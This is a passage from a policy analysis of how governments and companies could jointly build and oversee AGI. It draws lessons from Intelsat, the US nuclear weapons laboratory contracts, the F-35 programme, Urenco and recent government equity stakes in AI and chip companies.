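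Forethought also credits the US government with steering the technology towards geosynchronous satellites, which it says the armed forces wanted. However, letters from 1964 in the State Department's collection show that Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on military operations, told President Johnson that the Defense Department had designed a medium-altitude system. He warned that geosynchronous satellites would not meet its specifications. The department may have changed its preference after cancelling its own geosynchronous project, ADVENT, in 1962.

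COMSAT rejected a joint offer from AT&T and RCA to build medium-altitude satellites for several reasons, including cost. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, attributes the technology's development to conflict and negotiation among shifting alliances of governments and companies. This account fits the correspondence better than the idea that a government followed one settled plan. Intelsat is therefore only modest evidence that a joint project lets governments choose a safer or more useful path for a technology.

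### COMSAT's conflicting roles

COMSAT held 61 percent of the votes on the committee that supervised it. As Intelsat's manager, it prepared the budgets, recommended what kind of satellite to buy and selected most contractors. The committee set COMSAT's pay for this work. The treaty did not bar COMSAT from voting on its own pay, but the company needed other members' votes because this was a major decision. It also had to earn money for its shareholders while representing the United States.

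The treaty gave members some protection. COMSAT had to give any committee member the information they needed to do their job, and let members inspect its accounts. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs. But the treaty did not require the committee to publish this information. Members were supposed to take legal disputes to an impartial tribunal, though the agreement to set one up was not yet in force when Britain printed the treaty in 1966.

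COMSAT's roles came into conflict before the members signed. In early 1964 it was negotiating to provide satellite services to the Defense Department, which would have been a large and dependable customer. Under one version of the plan, the American armed forces would have used half the system's capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join such a system. General James O'Connell, Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, warned that the plan would make American support for a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The Defense Department dropped the plan, and the armed forces built their own satellites.

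COMSAT did not always agree with the US government, which it represented. A secret memo, now in the National Archives, describes a discussion of how the government should instruct COMSAT to vote on a European proposal for regional satellite systems. A COMSAT executive recommended voting for it, but an official named Miller was inclined to refuse. COMSAT had good commercial reasons to oppose competitors, so it is surprising that its executive was more accommodating than the official. The exchange also shows that Intelsat's other members were dealing with a manager whose votes the US government could direct.

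European officials became dissatisfied within a year, according to the US State Department's summary of the documents. They objected to American dominance and wanted to build national systems with American technical help. The US government said it was willing to help, but it wanted to discourage competitors to COMSAT. The Europeans' objections reflected a wider worry. In December 1967 an American government committee reported that some Europeans feared they were losing control over decisions about their industries, and even losing their national independence.

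None of the articles in Intelsat's interim agreements forbade members to build a separate system, although Forethought says that the agreements disallowed regional ones. The preamble did call for a single global system, but the real obstacle was that Europe had no rocket to launch its own satellites. A 1965 presidential order kept American rockets from carrying communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat. By November 1967, French and German officials were openly discussing a European system anyway.

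### From renegotiation to privatisation

The interim treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference open to all members. Governments began negotiating in February 1969. After two conferences failed to reach agreement, a working group drafted a text based on a compromise that Japan and Australia had proposed. A third conference finished the text in May 1971.

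The governments had hoped the new agreements would take effect by January 1970, but they did so only in February 1973. The interim rules applied until then, which suited the United States. Its negotiators had always wanted to prolong the interim period, when the country's technological lead was greatest.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own organisation, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
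| US votes | 61.0 percent, and never below 50.6 | At most 40 percent, however much it used the system |
| Main bodies | One committee, with votes in proportion to quotas | An assembly with one vote per country, and a board with seats based on shares |
| Separate systems | A single global system was the aim | Members could set them up through an agreed procedure |

The new agreements removed the worst conflict of interest, since COMSAT would no longer manage a system in which it was also the largest investor. They also ended the American majority. Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975) traces the change from a single global agency to a more complicated set of arrangements. Levy argues that as governments learned how much satellites could do, one agency could no longer accommodate all their political interests.

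The United States still controlled the technology at the beginning of the 1970s, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), but it accepted these losses. It had committed in 1964 to letting every member help determine policy, and it had already got most of the early choices it cared about.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Competition came first from domestic satellites and then from regional ones. Cowhey and Aronson describe in *The Great Satellite Shootout* how Orion, a small company with no satellites or known customers, led a challenge to Intelsat and COMSAT from 1983. The following year, President Reagan allowed American companies to compete. In 1988 the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable took away the satellites' price advantage.

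Because Intelsat could not charge rich and poor countries different prices, when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win influence. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The special rules for COMSAT's board and financing had already lapsed in March 2000, according to the US Code.

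### Would the same arrangement work for AGI?

Intelsat's founding supports one of Forethought's main claims, that a dominant country can accept limits on its control when it gets something in return. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, but it chose to share ownership, let allies block some major decisions, and later gave up its majority. In return, it gained influence abroad and access to foreign telephone networks. But Intelsat is only one successful case, and the United States gave up the most control after the decisions it cared about most had been made.

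The military comparison is much weaker. When Sweden and Austria objected to sharing satellites with the American armed forces, the Defense Department could build separate ones, and Intelsat's network was still useful for telephone calls and television. An AGI model would be hard to divide because the same weights would serve civilian and military users. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries or using AI to check that nobody puts the models to military use. Limiting membership would exclude most of the project's chip suppliers, and no one has shown that the AI checks would work.

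The US government also began with far more control over satellites than it has over AI. It had paid for much of the early research, and AT&T needed NASA to launch its Telstar satellites. No private company or European ally could reach orbit without US government help, so the government could decide who entered the business. Today it can restrict chip exports and, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed, access to models. But companies own most of the chips, employ the researchers and hold the weights. To merge their projects, a government would have to hire the companies, buy them or force them to take part.

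In 1962, Congress kept AT&T from controlling satellites even though it was one of the most powerful companies in the country. This was easier because no one was selling a commercial satellite service yet. AT&T lost a business it hoped to have, but it kept its telephone network and received the right to buy shares in COMSAT. AI developers, by contrast, would give up control of the business their investors have already paid for. COMSAT also raised only $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now invest that much in about a day.

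Failure would also matter more in an AGI project than it did for Intelsat. Under the Intelsat treaty, no investor owed the others compensation if a satellite broke down. That was reasonable because a breakdown lost money and interrupted service, and engineers could launch a replacement. A dangerous AGI could harm people in countries that had never joined the project, so a joint project would need rules on liability and shutdown that Intelsat's founders did not have to write.

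Some differences between AGI and satellites could make an agreement easier. Forethought points out that if AGI is worth an enormous amount, even a small share would be attractive, and that the United States depends on its allies for chips in a way it never did for satellites. Allies could therefore ask for better terms than Europe got in 1964, although the harder bargaining might take longer.

The interim bargain depended most on what both sides expected to happen next. The Europeans accepted American control because they thought the American lead would shrink and they could demand more at the next negotiation. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up power. Allies would therefore be safer insisting on strong rights from the start than accepting a promise to renegotiate.

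## Could AI companies work as contractors?

AI companies could build AGI as contractors if governments owned the data centres and the finished models and hired companies to do the training. The US government has a similar arrangement for its nuclear weapons laboratories, which it owns and private contractors run. It has replaced a contractor that performed badly, but this took years and was possible largely because the workforce could carry on under new management. An AI company has its own staff, software and commercial products, so it would be much harder to supervise or replace.

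### From tender to deployment

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire one or more companies, pay for the training and own the results. Suppose the project wants a model trained with ten times as much computation as any company would otherwise use. The table shows what would happen to that model at each stage of the plan.

| Step | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Budget, size of the run and terms of the tender | A simple majority of votes, which the United States holds alone |
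| Which company to hire | Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members |
| Limits on the model's basic aims | The same double majority |
| Safety policy for the training | Two thirds of the votes |
| Day-to-day training | The company, using the project's computers |
| Emergency shutdown | Leaders of the founding members, who all have access to kill switches |
| Whether the finished model is acceptable | The plan names no one |
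| Unlocking the stored weights | Two thirds of the founding members |
| When to deploy the model, and whether companies may sell it | The same double majority as for hiring |

Forethought's main proposal requires the double majority, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes, which could let the United States choose the contractor alone. It could do so if companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought the whole 23 percent on offer to outsiders and the project counted only voting shares. The United States would then own 52 of the remaining 77 percent, giving it 67.5 percent of the votes.

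The treaty also has no specific rule on dismissing a company. If members treated dismissal as an ordinary decision, the United States could fire the contractor by itself but would need its partners' agreement to hire another. The plan does not assign anyone to test the finished model, so the company that built it might do the testing. That company would know the most about the model, but it would also be waiting to be paid.

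### What would the project own?

The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part of them. This would protect a model in storage, but engineers need working access to train or improve it, so the contractor's own security would still matter.

The project would also need more than the weights to build the next model. The company would bring its own software, data and research methods, and would presumably keep them unless it agreed otherwise in the contract. Its staff would learn from every run, including failed experiments that don't affect the final weights. To change contractors, the project would have to buy a permanent licence to whatever the company brought in, along with the training code and full records of what went wrong. Companies would charge a lot for this, since a rival might later get their trade secrets.

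Members would vote on whether to let companies sell the finished model. The contractor might accept a lower fee in return for an exclusive licence, but the licence would give it an even greater advantage at the next tender. Licensing several companies on equal terms would create competition among their products. The project could avoid handing out copies of the weights by keeping them on its own computers and letting those companies sell access.

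A company could not count on a licence that depended on a later vote, so before starting work it would ask for either more money or the promise of a licence. A promise would attract more bidders, but it would also make it harder for members to keep a model off the market if the model turned out to be dangerous.

### How do the nuclear laboratories work?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, hires contractors to run eight government-owned weapons laboratories and plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains these contracts in its February 2025 report, *National Nuclear Security Administration*.

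Before each financial year, NNSA sets out what it expects from a contractor and how it will measure performance. The contractor then draws money directly from federal accounts to cover its costs, without sending invoices. At the end of the year, NNSA grades the work. Depending on the contract, the grade can affect the contractor's fee and earn it extra years on the contract. Contracts usually last five years, with options to extend them to ten.

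The government reimburses a contractor's costs when it cannot define the work well enough in advance to agree on a fixed price. A frontier training run is hard to define in advance because even the developers do not know exactly what a new model will be able to do.

The contractor's fee is small compared with the costs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs, costs about $2.5 billion a year to run, according to the Department of Energy (2019). The current contract could pay up to $50 million a year in fees, or 2 percent of that cost, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. The same percentage of a $1 trillion training run would be $20 billion, which is only a little over 2 percent of Anthropic's valuation in June 2026. The right to sell the model would probably matter more to a leading AI company than the fee.

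### Would enough companies bid?

Forethought names only three possible contractors, so if one of them refused the project's security rules, two would be left.

Competition for the Energy Department's contracts is not much stronger. The department received a median of three offers for its 15 largest contracts, and only a single offer for one of them, according to GAO figures published in ENR, a construction magazine. Contracts to run laboratories and plants attracted fewer bids than others (Washington Technology, *GAO calls on Energy Department to bolster competition for management contracts*, 2023). Some companies told GAO that they doubted the process was fair. GAO found no evidence of unfairness, but warned in *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) that the suspicion alone could discourage bidders.

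Officials sometimes extend a contract without holding a competition. NNSA, for example, has extended the contract of the Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia National Laboratories by up to ten years, to April 2037. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*.

An AGI project could protect itself by paying a second company to stay capable of doing the work. The second company could check the first one's code, repeat parts of its training on a smaller scale and practise taking over. The project would have to pay for extra staff and computing, and more people would have access to its secrets. Rivalry between the two companies could also bring back some of the pressure to cut corners that the project was meant to remove.

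NNSA has some of this protection, because different contractors run its three weapons design laboratories. But the Energy Department's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes some of the laboratory's capabilities as unique, so another laboratory could not simply take over all its work. Two AI companies could replace each other more easily if both had trained frontier models, though the second would fall behind unless the project gave it substantial work.

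### Would the project know what it was paying for?

In the 2022 financial year, the National Nuclear Security Administration had about 1,800 federal employees and its contractors had about 59,000, or about 33 for each federal employee. The contractors know far more about what happens at the sites than the agency does. The Government Accountability Office has listed the Energy Department's contract management as high-risk since 1990, because weak supervision left it open to waste and fraud.

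Open accounts, which show the client what its supplier spends, can reduce this disadvantage, but only if someone checks them. The laboratories' financial records are already part of the department's own. Yet from the early 1990s the department's inspector general let contractors audit themselves and did only limited checks on the results. *Department of Energy*, a July 2025 GAO report, says that over ten years nobody carried out the required audits of more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs. By then, some of those costs were too old for the government to recover.

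The inspector general began moving to independent audits in 2021 and now expects them to cost $43.7 million a year, more than twice the first estimate. That is about 0.15 percent of the more than $30 billion that the contractors spend annually. The office originally hoped to recover up to $48.75 million a year, which would roughly cover the cost of the audits.

An AI company's accounts would be harder to check. If the same researchers worked on the project and on the company's own products, auditors would have to examine the company's commercial work too, to make sure the project was not paying for it. Companies would probably resist this or charge more for it.

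The project could also pay companies in stages, after independent testers verified each result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes checkpoints that a project run by the US government could use for this purpose. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever its "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. She notes that this factor was two in OpenAI's safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's.

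The number of checks depends heavily on the factor chosen. If a new model has ten times the effective compute of the last one, a factor of two gives three checks during training, at two, four and eight times. A factor of four or six gives only one. If the new model has only three times the effective compute, a factor of four or six gives no check before training ends.

Each check could delay the work, and payment by results would give the company a reason to train the model to pass the tests. The testers would therefore have to keep some tests secret from the contractor. Agreeing on a fixed price for each stage would not remove the financial risk either. In another report, *National Nuclear Security Administration* (September 2025), GAO examined 252 fixed-price subcontracts at NNSA sites for construction, which is much more predictable than frontier AI. The subcontracts' final cost was 14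 percent above the contractors' initial estimates, mostly because costs rose after the contractors had awarded the work.

Audits and checkpoints only work if the client has experts. NNSA's federal workforce shrank from 1,991 to 1,755 between the first quarter of the 2025 financial year and the second quarter of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. At Hanford, a nuclear site where the department manages waste, officials can take up to ten years to qualify to oversee some projects, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*. An AGI project could not wait that long, so it would have to hire people from the companies it was supervising and pay them enough to leave.

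A client under pressure may hand decisions back to the contractor. The US Department of Energy's Office of Science has let laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approve key stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories. The department also plans fewer independent reviews of some larger projects. Officials expect these changes to save time and money. GAO warns in *Department of Energy* (2026) that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and mean that problems are found later, although the changes are too recent to have shown any effect.

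Hastings-Woodhouse wants to prevent this kind of drift with a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and technical staff could raise safety objections anonymously and have them formally resolved. These safeguards would slow the project, and the board would need members who understood the models but had no stake in the company.

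### How hard is it to replace a contractor?

In 2014, a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground repository in New Mexico. It leaked radiation and closed the repository for about three years. A subcontractor had packed the drum, but the accident was the last in a series of safety and management failures, and NNSA decided to end the Los Alamos operator's contract early.

NNSA asked for bids in October 2017, received four, and chose a new company, Triad National Security, in June 2018. Triad's first five-year term began that November, over four years after the accident and about a year after the request for bids. NNSA has since used all five of its one-year options to keep Triad until October 2028, according to GovCon Wire.

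The handover was planned to take only four months. The government owned the laboratory, and the incoming company could take over its workforce of about 12,000 people. The laboratory's director described the change as a new team of parent companies for the same mission. But one of Triad's three owners, the University of California, had also been the main partner in the dismissed company and had run Los Alamos alone until 2006.

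Changing operators at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, took much longer. In November 2020, NNSA invited bids for a single contract to run Pantex and Y-12, another weapons site. It chose a winner a year later, but the award was protested. In May 2022, NNSA cancelled the contract, worth about $23 billion, and decided to hire a separate operator for each site, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024). Pantex's new operator completed its takeover in November 2024, four years after NNSA first invited bids.

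The department often keeps its existing contractors. In 2026 alone, it kept the operators at Savannah River and Argonne, as Bennet reported in *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* and *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*. These operators may have earned their renewed contracts, but a client that rarely tries anyone else has little way of knowing. GAO reviewed 22 contracts from the 2015 financial year and found that for 16 of them the department had considered no alternatives beyond extending the contract or holding a new competition, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Directs DoE to Explore M&O Contracting Alternatives*.

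When Los Alamos changed operators, the old one could keep working until the new one was ready. An AGI project that had stopped trusting its contractor might have to remove it the same day, so the contract would need to let the project take over operations immediately. American agencies can already end a contract because the contractor has failed to perform or because ending it is in the government's interest. But this right would be of little use unless the project already controlled the data centres, passwords, code and records, and could offer the engineers jobs under a new employer.

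Those engineers could still refuse to transfer, since AI researchers have many other places to work, unlike Los Alamos physicists who want to keep designing nuclear weapons. The project could offer bonuses to people who stayed through a handover, and could require the second company to rehearse running the system from the written records. Both would cost money, and the rehearsals would also use computing power that could otherwise go to training.

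### What if the contractor sells competing products?

The laboratories offer little evidence about this problem, because their contractors can't sell nuclear weapons to other customers. An AI contractor would have a commercial business alongside the project. Even under Forethought's proposed ban on frontier training outside the project, it could sell smaller models. It could use the project's discoveries to improve those models, or keep its best people and ideas for its own products. If it also hoped to sell the project's model, it would have a reason to recommend an early release.

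A partial remedy is to put the project's work in a separate company. Triad's three owners set it up as a separate partnership, and Honeywell runs Sandia through a subsidiary. An AI company could likewise create a subsidiary with its own offices, computers and accounts. Staff would give up their shares in the parent company and wait a set period before returning to its product teams. Officials and testers would need similar restrictions, because they might otherwise go easy on a future employer.

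Researchers would want compensation for the shares, and some would refuse to join. The separation would also stop useful ideas from passing between the project and the company's products, and that exchange is part of the reason for hiring a leading developer. The waiting period might not have to be long, though, because AI methods change so quickly that much of what a researcher knows could be out of date within a year.

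### What would a second supplier cost?

A hypothetical project with a budget of $100 billion a year for five years might spend $90 billion a year on computing and pay its contractor the other $10 billion. For another $6 billion a year, it could pay a second company to maintain a smaller team and carry out practice runs.

If the project dismissed its first contractor, the second company would need two months to take over, while an unprepared replacement would need 12. Training would stop during the handover, delaying the project by the same number of months, and the project would still have to pay for its computers.

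| Cost over the whole project | Sole supplier | Second supplier ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | $450 billion | $450 billion |
| First supplier | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Second supplier | None | $30 billion |
| Total without a replacement | $500 billion | $530 billion |
| Idle computing during one replacement | $90 billion | $15 billion |
| Total with one replacement | $590 billion | $545 billion |

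The second supplier adds $30 billion, or 6 percent, to the budget and saves $75 billion in idle computing if the project has to replace the first. On cost alone, it is worth having if the chance of replacement exceeds 40 percent. If competition also made the first supplier charge 20 percent less, the project would save $10 billion and the threshold would fall to about 27 percent. Without that discount, the threshold would rise to 80 percent if the project could rent out its idle computers for half of what they cost.

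The financial case is weak on these figures, because few governments would hire a company they thought they had a 40 percent chance of dismissing. The safety case is stronger. A 12-month stop could use up the project's whole lead over a rival, so members might tolerate a contractor that broke the safety rules, and the contractor would know this. Six percent of the budget seems a reasonable price for being able to enforce the contract.

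### What would happen to public accountability?

Contracts can help with disclosure because they put a company's duties in writing. The Energy Department publishes the Los Alamos contract and many of its amendments online, and GAO publishes its audits. But a government can also restrict what contractors tell legislators. According to Defense Daily, President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their responses with it. Much of the contract for an AGI project would probably be secret.

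The client cannot be an independent judge, because it wants the project to succeed and shares the blame if it fails. At Los Alamos, some of the toughest outside scrutiny comes from New Mexico. In February 2026 the state announced fines of up to $16 million against the Energy Department over groundwater pollution near the laboratory (The Spokesman-Review, *New Mexico rebukes federal agency over nuclear waste at Los Alamos*). It later ordered the removal of 2,600 drums of waste and moved to revoke the underground repository's permit (WSOC-TV, *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*). New Mexico has this influence because it can regulate the sites and does not depend on the weapons programme's success. An AGI project would have no equivalent unless its treaty created an outside regulator or let national regulators inspect it. GAO works only for the US Congress, so the other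 members' parliaments would need their own auditors.

A contract allows the client to fine a company, withhold its fee or replace it, but the fines can be very small. In October 2026, NNSA proposed a penalty of $196,350 for the operator of a laboratory in Santa Barbara that had mishandled classified information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026). One of the violations was rated at the highest severity level, yet the penalty is less than half a percent of what the operator of Los Alamos could earn in fees in a year. Taxpayers would pay New Mexico's fines, because those are against the department.

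Losing the contract is a much heavier punishment. The operator that lost the Los Alamos contract could otherwise have kept it until 2026. An AGI project could threaten a company with this only if another company were ready to take over.

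## Could governments and companies share ownership?

Governments and companies could share ownership of AGI development by forming a joint venture, having governments buy stakes in existing companies, or opening those companies to investors worldwide. Each could spread the profits more widely than private ownership by a few investors does. But an owner can receive a large share of the profits without having any say in decisions, so the public would gain control only if the partners also agreed on votes, vetoes and outside supervision.

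### Who would bring what to Belfield's partnership?

In the US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership that Belfield proposes, the US government would secure land, permits and energy, and protect the site. AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers would bring expertise. Allies would bring money, chips and researchers, and large private investors could add funding. Belfield also lists cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, but he would prefer to build the cluster in the United States, where French or Norwegian power would be of little use.

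He leaves the partners to negotiate the structure and funding. They would begin with a pilot, jointly ordering the next generation of chips, building a cluster and training one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for something larger, so nobody would have to commit to the full cost at the start.

Members could use the finished model by sending requests to the partnership's computers. Alternatively, the partnership could license a company or public agency in each country to run a copy of the weights and adapt it to local needs. A local copy would keep working through a shutdown like Fable 5's.

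Belfield expects the partnership to eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects without a ban on private training runs. Chip suppliers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which would pass them on once it had moved to the next generation. By then, a company that wanted to stay at the frontier would have little choice but to join.

To avoid deadlock, Washington would consult its partners but not give them votes. Allies and companies would negotiate terms before joining, object when they disagreed, and leave if they were ignored. How much these options protect them depends on what they could still withhold. An ally can refuse to pay before construction starts, but if it leaves after the chips are installed in the United States, it loses its access while the cluster keeps running. Paying in stages helps partners keep leverage, because the project would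 regularly need new money and new chips.

### What did the F-35 partners get for their money?

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work with subcontractors from several partner countries. The partners fall into three tiers, depending on how much they paid. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its companies can bid for, and how early it gets aircraft. Britain, which contributed about $2 billion to development, was the only country in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second, and Canada, Australia, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third.

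Partners that paid more had more influence over the F-35 programme, but that influence was limited. In 2006 Britain threatened to pull out unless it could operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, and the United States gave it assurances. Three years later the United States still refused to give any partner the software's source code, the F-35's closest equivalent to model weights. It removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had paid more than $1 billion and its companies were making parts for the aircraft.

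The F-35's cost also rose steeply. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to spend about $233 billion to develop and buy 2,866 aircraft, or $81 million each. By 2012 it expected to spend about $396 billion on 2,457 aircraft, or $161 million each. Belfield gives $400 billion as the initial cost of research and development, but that figure matches the cost of developing and buying the whole fleet. Development alone cost well under $100 billion.

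The F-35 partners did not have to share the overruns, so the United States paid most of the extra development cost. If allies paid a fixed $150 billion towards a $1 trillion AGI project and its cost doubled, their share of the cost would drop from 15 to 7.5 percent. Those terms would suit the allies, but American negotiators who remember the F-35 would probably resist them.

### How do three governments supervise Urenco?

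Belfield compares the partnership's cluster to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to nuclear power stations. Urenco, an existing uranium enrichment company, belongs one third to the British government, one third to the Dutch government and one third to two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the arrangement in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so the treaty separates running the business from controlling the technology. Urenco's managers sell fuel, set prices and run the plants. A Joint Committee of officials from the three governments deals with secrecy, safeguards against military use, exports, transfers of centrifuge technology and changes of ownership. Each government has one vote, and the committee can act only if all three agree.

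Any of the three governments could stop Urenco from sharing its centrifuge technology with a company in another country, even if the deal would be very profitable. When Urenco agreed to make centrifuges jointly with the French company Areva, the three governments first negotiated another treaty with France, which they signed in 2005. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and the International Atomic Energy Agency separately check that no uranium goes missing.

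The German government owns no shares in Urenco, yet it has the same veto as the British and Dutch governments. Allies could ask for something similar in an AGI project. A government that could not afford a large stake could still have a veto over who receives the model weights. Private investors could own part of the company without being free to choose who buys the technology.

Urenco is a less encouraging example in other ways. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and used them to help Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Unanimity is also much easier among three governments than among the nine in Forethought's plan. Inspectors can measure uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure what an AI model can do or tell whether someone has copied it. The committee's members are officials who meet in private, and two of their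 governments profit from the company, so most of the independent judgement comes from the outside inspectors.

### The American government as a shareholder

A government can also buy stakes in existing companies. American politicians are discussing this form of shared ownership the most, but it would not create an international project, because a stake held by the US government would give its allies no ownership.

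In August 2025, the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say the Commerce Department demanded the shares, with almost no public debate, while ending a grant from the Biden administration. The stake's value later rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion in a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

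CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, of the US government's holdings at the beginning of December 2026. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008 but not these investments. Mint counts 43 deals, some of which give the government only warrants (rights to buy shares later).

In June President Trump said that the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate its shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was staying out. By July OpenAI had offered a 5 percent stake and was in early talks with the administration, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the other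 leading developers to give up 5 percent too, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has proposed a 50 percent public stake, held in a sovereign wealth fund.

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price, 5 percent of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each person in the United States, and half would be worth $625 billion, or about $1,800 per person. These are one-off values rather than yearly payments, and they would disappear if OpenAI failed.

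The talks do not appear to have produced a deal by the start of December. By then, Trump had become interested in a federal stake in Nvidia. He had not raised the idea with the company, but White House officials said people should take it seriously. Trump worried that the government might be accused of insider trading. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia did not need the government's help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

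### What could a government do with its shares?

Shareholders with votes elect a company's directors and approve major changes such as mergers, but they do not give orders to its engineers. Shareholders without votes receive only their part of any dividends and the money from selling their shares. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, even if it pays nothing. The table assumes that every ordinary share has one vote.

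| Government's stake | Share of profits | Power over the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent without votes | 5 percent | None |
| 5 percent with votes | 5 percent | Can tip a close vote, but loses if other large shareholders disagree |
| 50 percent with votes | 50 percent | Can block any shareholder decision, and needs very little support to choose the board |
| Golden share | Possibly none | Can veto the decisions listed in the agreement |

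The U.S. government's Intel shares carry votes, but it has no board seat and has agreed to vote almost entirely as the board recommends, so in practice its stake is close to a non-voting one. At U.S. Steel, the government holds a golden share, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

A golden share could matter more for AGI safety than a claim to half the profits, because a government could use it to veto moving the weights abroad, releasing a model or starting a training run above a certain size. But the government could get the same powers by passing a law. Legislators would debate the law in public, and it would apply to every developer.

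A non-voting stake does not guarantee that politicians will leave a company alone, because governments also have influence that does not depend on shares. Days before the Intel deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. In November 2026 the White House was, according to CBS News, instrumental in getting Nvidia's chief executive reinstated, though the government owned none of Nvidia. COMSAT had three directors appointed by the US president, even though the government held no shares in the company.

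### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI developer loses money if its regulators have to delay a profitable model or order an expensive recall. Suppose a safety order reduced OpenAI's value by 20 percent, or $250 billion. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $12.5 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $125 billion. Officials might still issue the order, but they would have a strong reason to look for a milder one.

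The government could also favour its own company over competitors. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Government contracts make this worse, because an agency choosing between two models would know that only one purchase would raise the value of the government's stake.

The US government already faces a version of this conflict that doesn't depend on owning shares. Under a rule from January 2026, companies that sell certain AI chips to China must give the government part of the proceeds, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. The department that decides whether the sales are safe enough to allow therefore brings in money when it approves them.

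Trump's own finances create another conflict of interest. His disclosures show that he owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, so he would gain if a government investment raised their price. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small public stake could still be worthwhile because it would return some of AI's profits to citizens. He also thinks companies might want one, since giving away a few percent could cost them less than strict regulation or an antitrust case, and might persuade politicians to leave them alone.

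To prevent this, Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund rather than in a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial role. The company would get no protection from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government purchasing and no automatic rescue if it ran out of money.

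These rules would stop an official from using the shares to give the company orders, but they would do less about the government's financial interest in the company. If the fund paid for schools or sent cheques to voters, a safety order that lowered the fund's value would be unpopular even if the law carefully separated the fund from the regulator. This problem grows with the government's stake, from small at 5 percent to serious at 50 percent. Congress could reduce it by letting a regulator act without the president's approval and by spreading the fund's investments across many industries.

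Wilkins and Tucker defend public ownership by arguing that citizens should have a say in how a few companies change their work and public life. They point out that many European and Asian governments hold stakes in large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. Their argument requires voting shares, which Kalash's safeguards rule out. A government that wanted both influence and impartial regulation would have to give the votes to trustees independent of ministers and decide who would hold those trustees accountable.

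### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, offers an alternative to an international project. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Each company's host government would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

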